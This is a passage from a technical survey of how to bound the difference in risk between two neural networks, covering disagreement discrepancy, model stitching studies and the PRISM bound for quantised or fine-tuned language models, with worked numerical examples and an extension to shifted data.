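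Some of the ETC values are also impossible as described. Gao uses as many subtasks as there are target labels, so a two-label target has two subtasks, and their entropy can't exceed 1 bit. But three of the four values for two-label targets are between 1.04 and 1.18. Until someone repeats the experiment, it gives little reason to prefer these measures.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Data needed | Assumption | Reported tightness | What stands for the head |
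|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement discrepancy | Labelled proxy data, unlabelled target data | The critic implies at least the true increase in error | 15 points from the true error with logits, 28 with features | The critic, a worst-case head on the same features |
| Overlap-aware version | The same | The same outside the overlap, and no more error on the target inside it | Tighter than the original | The critic |
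| Task-relatedness | Labelled reference and target data | A limit on the steepness of the loss, and matching class proportions | 0.28 to 1.57 above the measured cross-entropy on digits | No term, because the target gets a new head |
| Feature overlap and task complexity | Labelled proxy data, unlabelled target data | The proof has gaps that no stated assumption fills | No numerical bound | Only the KL term, which ignores head mismatch |

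These numbers can be compared with the margin from a small labelled sample. With n labelled target images, the true error exceeds the measured error by more than √[log(1/δ)/(2n)] with probability at most δ, whatever the shift. For δ = 0.01, about 100 images give a margin of 0.15, which equals the average gap of the critic on logits, and about 30 images give a margin equal to that of the critic on features. The ecologists could label 100 night images in an afternoon, without any assumption about critics. The disagreement discrepancy is more useful to someone who must check hundreds of cameras or whose labels require a biopsy.

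The task-relatedness bound needs target labels, so anyone who can compute it can also train the new head and measure its loss directly. The bound saves time when there are many networks to choose from. According to Mehra and colleagues, the simplified version takes three to four minutes per network, while fully fine-tuning one takes almost a day.

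## Stitching: one network's features with another network's head

Model stitching builds the hybrid predictor used in the first section's argument and measures its risk. It joins the first part of one trained network (the front) to the last part of another (the receiver) through a small map, and trains only the map. If the stitched network makes only slightly more errors than the receiver's original network, the front's features can replace that network's own features on this task.

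The cut can also come earlier than the last layer, in which case all the receiver's remaining layers act as a nonlinear head.

### The first experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with a 43% error rate on ImageNet, with those of three other networks in turn. One network was trained on ImageNet, one on pictures of places, and one on both. They connected each network's early layers to the rest of AlexNet with a layer of linear filters, which they fitted using ImageNet labels.

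| Error on ImageNet (%), by place of the cut | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on places | Front trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Third | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| Fifth | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a map between their features, the error was above 99% because the two networks use different coordinates. With a map, the first layer was fully interchangeable, even between networks trained for different tasks. The later layers were more specialised, and the front layers trained on places lost 22 points when stitched at the fifth layer.

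*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus the receiver's. This is the feature difference of the hybrid argument, except that the map is chosen to minimize the risk. The penalty was at most about 3 points for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most about 5 points between a network trained with labels and one whose features were learned without labels.

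The penalty can also be negative. When Bansal and colleagues put the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the stitched network had a lower error than the one trained on 10,000.

These results depend on the map being simple, since a powerful map could learn the task itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in a front with random weights and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. When they instead fine-tuned all of the receiver's layers, the result could fail to distinguish a trained front from a random one.

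### A linear head adds nothing to the test

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) analyses stitching with squared loss and linear maps. Let f₁ be the first network's features and g₂ the second network's head. The stitching error is the lowest risk of g₂(S f₁(x)) over all matrices S. The excess stitching risk is this error minus R₂, the lowest risk that the second network's model class can reach.

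If both heads are linear, the stitching error equals the lowest risk of any linear head on f₁. Suppose the receiver's head is (1, 0.5) and the best head on the front's two features is (3, −1). A map that sends the features (u, v) to (3u − v, 0) makes the receiver's head output 3u − v, which is the best head's prediction. A suitable map exists for any other nonzero receiver's head too. Stitching at the last layer with an unrestricted linear map is therefore equivalent to retraining the last layer. It measures how good the front's features are and gives no information about the receiver's head.

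This equality requires that the map can reproduce every possible head, which the lemma does not state. The map can do so if the head's weight vectors, one per output, are linearly independent. A ten-class classifier with hundreds of features normally meets this condition. A language model that scores tens of thousands of words from a few thousand features can't, so stitching may give a higher loss than refitting the head.

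### Kernel alignment and nonlinear heads

For nonlinear heads, Insulla and colleagues relate stitching to kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. For each network, take the dot product of the feature vectors of every pair of images and arrange the results in a table K. The alignment is

A = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score lies between 0 and 1, and rotating either network's features does not change it. Subtracting the average features first gives centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used version.

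Their theorem assumes that g₂ has a Lipschitz constant κ. Let Ã be the smallest average squared distance between S f₁(x) and f₂(x) over all matrices S, which is the error left after predicting the receiver's features from the front's by linear regression. After taking square roots, the bound is

√R_stitch ≤ √R₂ + κ√Ã.

The proof adapts the Lipschitz argument of the first section to squared loss. On each input, the stitched network's error is the receiver's error plus the change in output caused by stitching. The root mean square of that change is at most κ√Ã, so by the triangle inequality the stitched network's root mean square error is at most √R₂ + κ√Ã. If R₂ = 0.04, κ = 1 and Ã = 0.01, the stitching error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09, so it exceeds R₂ by at most 0.05.

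The alignment score A does not appear in the bound. Both A and Ã depend on how far the main patterns of variation in the two networks overlap, but A weights each overlap by the strength of the patterns in both networks, while Ã uses only the strength of the receiver's pattern. Insulla and colleagues conclude that alignment is sufficient for stitching but not necessary.

Stitching can be exact even when alignment is low. For example, let a and b be uncorrelated quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the front compute (0.1a, b) and the receiver (a, 0.1b). Rescaling turns either pair exactly into the other, so Ã is 0 and stitching adds no error in either direction. But the alignment is only 0.02, because each network's strong feature is the other's weak one. A nonlinear receiver can also be completely insensitive to some directions, and errors in those directions then don't matter.

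The first half holds without qualification only when A is exactly 1, where the features agree up to a rotation and a common scale. Suppose the front computes only a, the receiver computes (a, 0.1b), and the quantity to predict is b. The receiver multiplies its second feature by 10 and makes no errors. The alignment is 0.99995, but the front contains no information about b, so the stitched network can do no better than always predict 0, which has a risk of 1. This matches the theorem's bound, which is exactly 1 for κ = 10 and Ã = 0.01. A high alignment score therefore guarantees that stitching adds little risk only for heads that are not too steep.

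### From stitching to a difference in risk

The same quantities can bound how much worse the first model is than the second, provided that the first model's class contains the stitched network. The stitched network's risk is then at least R₁, the lowest risk in that class, so √R₁ ≤ √R₂ + κ√Ã. In the numerical example, R₁ is at most 0.09. The condition can hold when the first network has more layers after its cut than the second. For example, if three layers remain in the first network and two in the second, three layers may be able to represent the map followed by the two layers. To bound the difference in both directions, the two heads must come from the same class up to a linear layer.

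R₁ and R₂ are the lowest risks in their classes, and the argument does not use the front's actual head. For the ecologists, such a bound could limit the risk of the daytime features with the best possible head. It has a feature term but no head term, so it would not limit the risk of the daytime classifier with its actual head.

### Three ways to fit the map

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compare several ways of finding the map:

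- **Labels.** Train the map to minimise the stitched network's loss on the task. The labels can be the true ones or the receiver's own predictions.
- **Paired features.** Run the same images through both networks and fit the map by least squares, so that the front's features come as close as possible to the receiver's. This needs no labels.
- **Rotation.** Do the same, but allow only rotations and reflections. If the rows of A and B are the two networks' features for the same images, and AᵀB = UDVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, the best such map is UVᵀ.

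The stitched networks had the same design but different random starts. Stitching two copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, gave nearly full accuracy when the map between them was fitted using labels. Fitting the map by least squares on paired features did clearly worse and failed at several layers, though it worked fairly well at many others. At later layers, rotations were as accurate as least-squares maps.

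The label-fitted map should have the lowest risk of the three, since it is trained to minimise risk over a class of maps that includes the other two. The choice of map therefore changes how the excess risk divides between features and head. In the first section's example, the features account for 0.06 of the excess risk if the hybrid uses a rotation, but only 0.03 if it uses a label-fitted map at the last layer, which does as well as the best head.

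Each method can also mislead. A rotation keeps all lengths and angles, so it can exaggerate the feature difference. In the example with (0.1a, b) and (a, 0.1b), the best rotation leaves an average squared distance of 1.62, which rescaling would remove. Least squares can rescale, but it favors high-variance directions whether or not the head uses them. The distance can therefore be tiny when the front lacks a weak feature that the head needs, as in the example where the alignment was 0.99995, or large because of directions that the head ignores.

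A map fitted to labels can give the receiver's head inputs that its own network never produced and still lead to the right answers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) suspected this in *Model Stitching* when they stitched late layers of one small network into much earlier layers of another and got high accuracy. Early and late layers normally compute different things, so high accuracy is a poor sign that the features match.

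Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested the suspicion on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers. They measured how often each method ranked a layer as most similar to itself when comparing layers within one network, and to the corresponding layer when comparing two networks.

| Correct layer identified (%) | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
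|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching with labels | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Stitching with paired features | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |

When the stitching map was fitted with labels, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to distinguish the receiver's normal features from those it computes for unrelated images, and applied these detectors to the stitched features. The detectors separated most label-fitted features from normal ones almost completely, in some cases even when the map joined a layer to itself and started from the identity. Maps fitted to paired features produced normal-looking features whenever the stitched network was accurate.

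### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) argue in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that even perfect stitching does not show that two networks use the same information. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits, using a different colour for each digit. One network learned to classify by colour and another by shape. Stitching the colour network's features into the shape network at any layer gave higher accuracy on these images than the shape network had alone.

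The colour network might have retained some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a front on plain coloured images with no digit and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, using only plain coloured images to fit and test the map. The stitched network classified 100% of these images correctly at every layer where they stitched, while the receiving network was 99.0% accurate on its own grey digits.

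They then replaced the front of the network with random vectors, generated in one cluster per class. Stitching in this noise at the first block of a large ImageNet classifier gave only 4.8% accuracy, but it gave 96.6% at the third block and 100% at later blocks, compared with 76.1% for the classifier on real photographs. In another test, they stitched features from an ImageNet classifier into the last layer of a network trained to recognise ten birds by their song, and the result separated ten kinds of photograph with 88.4% accuracy.

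Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering, and stitching accuracy fell when they added noise that blurred the clusters. The linear theory predicts the same at the last layer. If the head's class vectors are linearly independent, stitching amounts to fitting a new head, and a new head can label well-separated clusters regardless of what produced them.

The objection affects any inference from one distribution to another, but not the hybrid inequality, which concerns risk on a single distribution and holds regardless of how the networks work. For example, if the backgrounds had random colours, the colour network would do no better than guessing, even though stitching on the original images showed no difference between the two networks.

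Failed stitching is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity treat it as evidence that two networks differ, even when the map was fitted to labels. Smith and colleagues reply that training may not have found a good map. With cross-entropy and a linear head, finding the best map is a convex problem with no poor local minima, so failure is informative if training ran long enough. Smith and colleagues' objection still applies to stitching at earlier layers.

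### Replies and stricter tests

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept these findings but think stitching can be repaired. They trained one network on ordinary small photographs and another on copies in which the colour of a single pixel revealed the class. The second network performed barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. Its deep layers still stitched well into the first network, whether the map was fitted with true labels, the receiver's predictions, paired features or the activations of later layers. Replacing labels with paired features, as Balogh and Jelasity recommend, therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself.

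Their repair changes the images used to fit the map:

1. For each training photograph, start from random noise and adjust it until the front computes almost the same features for it as for the photograph.
2. Run the adjusted noise through the receiver alone and record its activations or predictions.
3. Fit the map so that the stitched network reproduces them, then test it on ordinary photographs.

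The front's features are the same for the photograph and the noise. If the receiver relies on the same information as the front, its response should be nearly the same too, and the map can learn the right correspondence. If it relies on something the front ignores, its response to the noise is unrelated to the photograph, and the map learns the wrong correspondence. With this procedure, similarity fell to chance for the pixel network, and it fell more sharply for other fronts the more their training differed from the receiver's. Fitting the map to true labels doesn't provide this test, because the noise keeps the photograph's label and the receiver's response to the noise is never used in the fitting.

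The test is demanding because the adjusted noise need not resemble any photograph, so a receiver may respond differently to it even if both networks would behave alike on every possible photograph. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found no single best way to fit the map, and acknowledge that there is no true measure of similarity to check the results against. Their experiments cover only image classifiers.

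In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) objects that stitching works in only one direction and can draw on parts of the front's features that have no effect on the front's own behaviour. Grant's method learns a rotation for each network that separates the directions that affect its behaviour from the rest. It then replaces the contents of the behaviour-affecting directions in one network with those from the other, does the same in reverse, and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. A colour network that carries unused information about shape could pass an ordinary stitching test because of that information, which the two-way test is designed to exclude. Grant applied the method mainly to small networks trained on counting tasks, but also used it to find differences between versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic.

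## The PRISM bound: aligning two language models' features and comparing their output layers

The PRISM bound of Lin and Sun limits the difference between two language models' risks using only their heads and their features on the same text. Unlike measuring a stitched network's risk, computing the bound doesn't require training a map or running the network.

At each position in a text, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The features at that position form a row of d numbers, z. The head is a matrix H with d rows and one column h_j for each token j, and the product zH contains a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to y, the token that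 comes next. In Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's model with 8 billion parameters, d is 4,096 and there are 128,256 tokens.

Developers make many variants of one such model, such as quantised variants, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory, and fine-tuned variants, which have had further training. Lin and Sun call the original model, here the base model, the "target" and the variant the "proxy", hence the subscripts T and P. L_T and L_P are the two models' average cross-entropies on the same text, whereas R_T and R_P were risks on two different distributions. The models must have the same feature dimension d.

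The hybrid gives the variant's features, after an alignment W, to the base model's head. Its risk is L_H = E[ℓ(z_P W H_T, y)]. W stands to the right of z_P because the features are rows, and it can be any orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation or reflection. As in the first section, the triangle inequality gives a feature difference and a head difference:

|L_T − L_P| ≤ |L_T − L_H| + |L_H − L_P|.

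### The gradient and its largest length

In the first difference both models use the head H_T, so what matters is how fast the loss changes when the feature vector moves. Lin and Sun calculate the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to z:

∇ℓ = Σ_j p_j h_j − h_y = Σ_{j≠y} p_j (h_j − h_y).

The first expression is the probability-weighted average of all token vectors minus the vector of the correct token. The second follows because the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the correct token is "deer" and the model gives it probability 0.7, with 0.2 for "boar" and 0.1 for "hare". The gradient is then 0.2 times the vector from deer to boar plus 0.1 times the vector from deer to hare. Its length is at most 0.3 times the length of the longer of these two vectors.

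In general, the gradient is no longer than (1 − p_y) times the largest distance between any two token vectors. Since 1 − p_y is at most 1, that distance can serve as the Lipschitz constant:

K_feat = max over j, k of ‖h_j − h_k‖.

No smaller constant works for every feature vector. If z points from one of the two most distant tokens towards the other and is long enough, the model gives the second token a probability close to 1. If the first token is the correct one, the gradient's norm is then almost K_feat.

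K_feat is 2.61 for Llama-3.1-8B. The usual constant is √2, the Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy with respect to the logits, times the spectral norm of H_T. It equals 133.8 for the same model, about 51 times as large as K_feat. For Qwen3-8B, K_feat is 3.46 and the usual constant is 220.9.

The usual constant is so large because it includes the component shared by all token vectors. Adding the same vector c to every token vector adds z·c to every logit, which does not change the softmax output. But H_T then stretches c by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With 128,256 tokens, a shared vector of length 0.26 is enough to produce a constant of about 134. K_feat excludes this effect because it depends on distances between token vectors, which do not change when the same vector is added to all of them.

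For each token, the loss therefore changes by at most K_feat · ‖z_T − z_P W‖ when z_P W replaces z_T. Averaging over all tokens gives

|L_T − L_H| ≤ K_feat · E‖z_T − z_P W‖ ≤ K_feat · √(E‖z_T − z_P W‖²).

Each step can make the bound larger than the true difference. When both models predict a token with a probability of about 0.99, the gradient norm is at most about 0.01 K_feat, but the bound uses the full K_feat. If the loss rises by 0.1 on one token and falls by 0.1 on another, the average loss does not change, but the bound counts both changes. The last step replaces the average distance with the root mean square. If 99 tokens have a distance of 0 and one has a distance of 10, the average distance is 0.1 and the root mean square is 1.

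### Scale and shape

Lin and Sun use the squared distance because it splits exactly into two parts. Let ρ_T be the root mean square length of the base model's feature vectors and ρ_P that of the variant's. Let Ω_W be the average dot product of z_T and z_P W, divided by ρ_T ρ_P. It lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 only if the aligned features are a fixed positive multiple of the base model's features. Expanding the square gives

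E‖z_T − z_P W‖² = ρ_T² + ρ_P² − 2ρ_T ρ_P Ω_W = (ρ_T − ρ_P)² + 2ρ_T ρ_P (1 − Ω_W).

The middle expression is the law of cosines, with Ω_W as the cosine. W has to be orthogonal because otherwise z_P W could differ in length from z_P. The identity holds exactly for any set of tokens and any orthogonal W.

The scale part, (ρ_T − ρ_P)², measures the difference in the features' overall length. If all features become 10% longer, all logits grow by 10% and the model becomes more confident, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The shape part, 2ρ_T ρ_P(1 − Ω_W), measures the rest of the difference between the features.

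For example, let ρ_T = 1, ρ_P = 1.1 and Ω_W = 0.98. The scale part is 0.01 and the shape part is 0.044, so the root mean square distance is √0.054 ≈ 0.23. If the most distant token vectors are 2 apart, the feature term is 0.46. The scale and shape parts add up to the squared distance, but the feature term can't be split the same way because it uses the square root of their sum. The shape part alone would give a feature term of 0.42 and the scale part alone 0.20, which add up to 0.62 rather than 0.46.

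The shape part also includes some changes in length. Suppose all the original features have length 1, and the variant multiplies the features of half the tokens by 1.2 and the others by 0.8. No feature changes direction, but ρ_P is about 1.02, so the scale part is only 0.0004 and the shape part makes up nearly all of the total of 0.04. A large shape part therefore does not prove that the features have changed direction.

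The feature term can easily be too large to be useful. Llama's features have a root mean square length of about 140, so even if the scales are equal, the feature term is below 1 only when Ω_W exceeds about 0.999996.

The root mean square distance under the best rotation is the classical Procrustes distance. The closest earlier result that Lin and Sun cite is in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), which proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised features constrains the difference between the signals decoded linearly from them, averaged over decoders. The PRISM bound instead concerns one particular head and its cross-entropy.

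### The head term

In the second difference, |L_H − L_P|, both terms use the variant's features z_P. The hybrid multiplies them by W H_T and the variant multiplies them by H_P, so their logits differ by z_P ΔH, where ΔH = W H_T − H_P.

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct token. Its squared length is Σ_j p_j² − 2p_y + 1, which is at most 2(1 − p_y) and therefore at most 2. The loss thus changes by at most √2 · ‖z_P ΔH‖. Taking the root mean square over all tokens gives

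|L_H − L_P| ≤ √2 · ‖Σ_P^{1/2} (W H_T − H_P)‖_F,

where Σ_P = E[z_Pᵀ z_P] contains the average products of the variant's features, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Lin and Sun call Σ_P a covariance, although they do not subtract the average features.

As in linear regression, a difference between two heads matters only to the extent that the features it applies to are active in the data. Suppose there are two features and three tokens, and that the first feature has a mean square of 1.21 while the second is always 0. The two heads differ by (0.2, −0.2, 0) in the row for the first feature and by (5, −5, 0) in the row for the second. The first row contributes 1.21 × 0.08 ≈ 0.097 to the sum under the square root. The second contributes 0 × 50 = 0, because no logit on this text depends on the second feature. The head term is therefore √2 · √0.097 ≈ 0.44.

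If the second feature has a mean square of only 0.01, its row contributes 0.5 and the head term rises to 1.09. So a feature that rarely appears in the data can dominate the head term if the heads differ enough on it.

Adding the same vector to every token's column in the variant's head shifts all logits at a position by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. K_feat is also unchanged, but the head term can grow. For example, raising each of 128,256 logits by 0.01 is a change with Euclidean norm 0.01 × √128,256 ≈ 3.6, which can increase the head term by as much as √2 × 3.6 ≈ 5.1. Subtracting the average column of ΔH from each of its columns before computing the term would remove this increase, and the bound would still hold.

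The head term can also greatly overstate the effect of differences that do change predictions. Suppose each logit rises or falls by 0.01, depending on the token. The head term is again 5.1. But applying the gradient argument to the logits instead of the features shows that the loss changes by at most the largest logit change minus the smallest, which is 0.01 − (−0.01) = 0.02. This limit is never larger than √2 · ‖z_P ΔH‖, but computing it requires the change in every logit at every position, while Lin and Sun's formula needs only Σ_P and the two heads.

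### The theorem

Combining the two terms gives the PRISM bound. For every orthogonal W,

|L_T − L_P| ≤ K_feat · √[(ρ_T − ρ_P)² + 2ρ_T ρ_P (1 − Ω_W)] + √2 · ‖Σ_P^{1/2} (W H_T − H_P)‖_F.

In the running example, the feature term is 0.46 and the head term is 0.44, so the risks of the two models differ by at most 0.90. The bound applies to the absolute difference, so it also limits how much better the variant can be.

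The right-hand side does not depend on the next token y, so anyone who can run both models on unlabelled text can compute the bound. But because the inequality holds for each token whatever y is, the bound has to cover the labels on which the two models' losses differ most, which is one reason it is loose.

The theorem holds exactly on the text the models were run on, without a sampling-error term, because every step of the proof holds for averages over any set of tokens. To hold with probability at least 1 − δ on new text from the same distribution, the bound needs an extra term, b · √[2 log(2/δ)/N]. Here N is the number of sampled texts and b is the largest possible difference between the two models' average losses on one text. With b = 1, N = 512 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.12. Lin and Sun point out that b is a worst-case constant that can't be observed directly.

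In the usual test, both models receive the same reference text and score each next token, which is called teacher forcing. Lin and Sun note that the proof also holds if the variant generates the text and both models then score it, in which case the bound covers the difference on that generated text.

The opposite hybrid, with the base model's features and the variant's head, would make the Lipschitz constant depend on the variant's head. Lin and Sun use the base model's head instead, so their constant K_feat is the same for every variant of one base model and cannot affect how the bound ranks them.

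### Lengths that misjudge effects

K_feat gives a feature difference of a given length the same weight in every direction, but the difference's effect on the logits depends on its direction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) reports that the output layer has an effective null space, a set of directions that it maps to almost nothing. Some neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, which lengthens the model's internal vector without directly changing the logits. If a variant differs from its base model only in these directions, the feature term counts the full length of a difference that has almost no direct effect on the logits.

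Measuring differences in the logits would fix this problem, but the squared length of a change in the logits counts all tokens equally, while the prediction depends mainly on the few plausible ones. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of a sentence about pouring milk that could continue with "cup" or "glass". Suppose the model gives each a probability of one half. If one logit rises by a small ε and the other falls by ε, the squared length of the change is 2ε² and the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ε²/2. The same change to two implausible tokens has the same squared length but almost no effect on the prediction.

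Xu tested how much this matters in ten open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, by changing the vector that enters the head. The changes were of equal length and lay either within the 5% of directions that the head amplifies least or along random directions. Changes in the least amplified directions moved the logits less than random ones but, on average, changed the predictions and the loss several times as much. According to Xu, these directions carry a large share of the difference between the model's leading candidates. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

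The PRISM bound holds in all these cases because it assumes the worst direction. But two variants with the same feature term can have very different losses. The head term has a similar weakness, because it is √2 times the root mean square length of a change in logits. Xu also compressed the head itself by discarding the directions it amplifies least. This changed the logits less than discarding random directions but raised the loss more, so a developer who picked the compression with the smaller logit change would get the higher loss.

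### Identity or best rotation

The theorem holds for every orthogonal W, so the developer has to choose one. Lin and Sun use W = I in most of their experiments. The head term is then √2 · ‖Σ_P^{1/2}(H_T − H_P)‖_F, which is 0 whenever the variant keeps the base model's head. Variants often keep it, because LoRA fine-tuning usually leaves the head frozen and some quantisation methods do not compress it.

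The other choice is the rotation that minimises the feature term, found by singular value decomposition, as in stitching. If Z_T and Z_P are the matrices whose rows are the two models' features, Ω_W then equals the sum of the singular values of Z_TᵀZ_P divided by the product of the Frobenius norms of Z_T and Z_P, the largest value any rotation can reach. The feature term is therefore never larger than it is with the identity. The two choices coincide when Z_TᵀZ_P is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Lin and Sun argue that this is approximately true for mild quantisation, which adds only a little noise to the features.

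However, the rotation that best aligns the features may increase the head term. Suppose the two base features are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1, and the head has 100 tokens whose vectors are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Fine-tuning turns all the features by an angle whose cosine is 0.98 and leaves the head unchanged. With W = I, the head term is 0 and the feature term is 2 × √(2 × 2 × 0.02) = 0.57. The best rotation turns the features back, so the feature term is 0. But it also turns the base head, moving each token vector by 0.2. The head term is then √2 × √(100 × 0.04) = 2.83, which makes the bound five times as large as with W = I.

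The difference is due to the number of tokens, because K_feat depends only on the two most distant token vectors, while the head term sums over all of them. With four evenly spaced tokens the two choices would give the same bound, and with more tokens the identity gives the smaller one. This favours the identity for a language model with a frozen head and a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

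When the head has changed too, the identity can be far worse. Let the base features be (a, b), again uncorrelated with a mean square of 1, and let the head have two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the logits are a and b. The variant rotates both the features and the head by 90 degrees, which gives features (−b, a) and token vectors (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Its logits are also a and b, so the two models make the same prediction on every input.

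With W = I, the bound is nevertheless large:

- The average dot product of (a, b) and (−b, a) is 0, so Ω is 0. The two scales are equal, with ρ² = 2, so the mean squared distance is 2 × 2 × (1 − 0) = 4. K_feat is √2, and the feature term is 2√2 ≈ 2.83.
- The squared entries of H_T − H_P add up to 4 and Σ_P is the identity matrix, so the head term is √2 × 2 ≈ 2.83.

The two terms total 5.66, although the true difference is 0. Guessing evenly between two tokens has a loss of only log 2 ≈ 0.69. The best rotation reverses the quarter turn, which makes both terms 0. This problem is smaller for a quantised copy because it starts in the same coordinates as its base model.

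The bound can be positive for two models with identical predictions, even with the best rotation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem about softmax models that always make the same predictions. Under a condition that most language models easily meet, an invertible linear map relates the two models' features, and the corresponding inverse map relates their heads. The feature map need not be a rotation. In the example, suppose the variant doubles the first feature and halves the second, and its head does the reverse. The logits are still a and b, and the best rotation is now the identity. The mean squared distance between the features is (2 − 1)² + (0.5 − 1)² = 1.25, which gives a feature term of √2 × √1.25 ≈ 1.58. The head term is also 1.58.

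| Change in the variant | Bound with W = I | Bound with the best rotation | True difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small turn of the features, head unchanged, 100 tokens | 0.57 | 2.83 | at most 0.57 |
| Quarter turn of features and head, 2 tokens | 5.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Features stretched, head adjusted to match, 2 tokens | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 |

The hybrid argument and both Lipschitz steps hold for any matrix W, and allowing any W would make the bound 0 in the last row. Only the split into scale and shape requires W to be orthogonal. Lin and Sun restrict W to orthogonal matrices because these preserve the geometry of the features. This makes the feature term easier to interpret but sometimes much looser.

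The inequality holds for both choices of W, so one can compute both bounds and keep the smaller. The W that minimises the sum of the two terms would give a tighter bound, but Lin and Sun note that it has no closed form. They add that solving for it numerically would mix scale, shape and head, which they want to report separately.

A large bound is therefore not evidence that two models behave differently. Nielsen and colleagues prove the stronger result that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their features. In their construction, the two models arrange the token vectors differently, but each input's features lie next to the same token's vector in both. As the token vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of the same answers, while their features stay as different as before. They also found that image classifiers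 trained on the same data had substantially different features despite performing similarly well.

### When the data change

Lin and Sun compare two models on the same distribution. They do not prove a result for shifted data, but one follows from their proof in a few lines.

Let m(x) be the density of the inputs on which someone has run both models, and t(x) the density of the target inputs. Suppose that t(x) ≤ B · m(x) for every x, so that no input is more than B times as common on the target. For any quantity g(x) that is never negative, the target average is then at most B times the measured average, since

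E_t[g] = E_m[g · t/m] ≤ B · E_m[g].

Each term of the PRISM bound is a constant times the square root of such an average. For the feature term, g is ‖z_T − z_P W‖², and for the head term, g is ‖z_P ΔH‖². Both terms therefore grow by a factor of at most √B. K_feat stays the same because it depends only on the base model's head.

Suppose that 10% of the measured texts are computer code and 90% are prose, while the target has equal amounts of both and the distribution within each kind is unchanged. Code is five times as common in the target, so B = 5 and both terms grow by a factor of at most √5 ≈ 2.24. If the mean squared distance between features is 1 on prose and 4 on code, its square root rises from √1.3 ≈ 1.14 to √2.5 ≈ 1.58, a factor of 1.39. The factor would reach 2.24 only if the models differed on code alone.

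The factor √B can be sharpened when the inputs with the largest t/m are rare on the target. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) studies shifts with a limit on the mean square of t/m over the measured data, as well as shifts with a limit B on t/m itself. Let V² be this mean square, which is never larger than B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average distance on the target is at most V times the root mean square distance on the measured data. The same holds for the logit differences in the head term, so V can replace √B in both. In the example of code and prose, V² = 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.78, and the factor is 1.67 instead of 2.24. The gain is larger if some kind of text makes up 0.1% of the target and is 1,000 times rarer in the measured data, because √B is then about 32 and V is about 1.4.

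The head term also has its own bound, which depends only on the variant's features. Let Σ_t be the matrix of average products of these features on the target, and let κ be the largest ratio of vᵀΣ_t v to vᵀΣ_P v over all directions v. The head term then grows by a factor of at most √κ. √κ is never larger than √B, because a bound on the density ratio also bounds the ratio of average squares in every direction. Pathak and Ma (2024), in *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso*, note this for a target whose inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. In the linear regression example where κ was 400, the head term could grow by a factor of 20.

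κ can also be finite when B is not. Colour photographs never contain infrared images, so B is infinite for the ecologists. But if a network turns both kinds into features that vary in the same directions, κ may be small. The reverse problem arises in directions that the measured data hardly use. In the example with three tokens, let the second feature have a mean square of 0.01 on the measured data and 1 on the target, while the first stays the same. κ is 100, and the head term rises from 1.09 to 10.0, close to the limit of 10.9. If the second feature is always 0 on the measured data, κ is infinite, and no measurement on those data limits the head term on the target.

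Let L_T′ and L_P′ be the two models' risks on the target. The combined bound is

L_P′ ≤ L_T′ + √B · K_feat · √[(ρ_T − ρ_P)² + 2ρ_T ρ_P (1 − Ω_W)] + √κ · √2 · ‖Σ_P^{1/2} (W H_T − H_P)‖_F,

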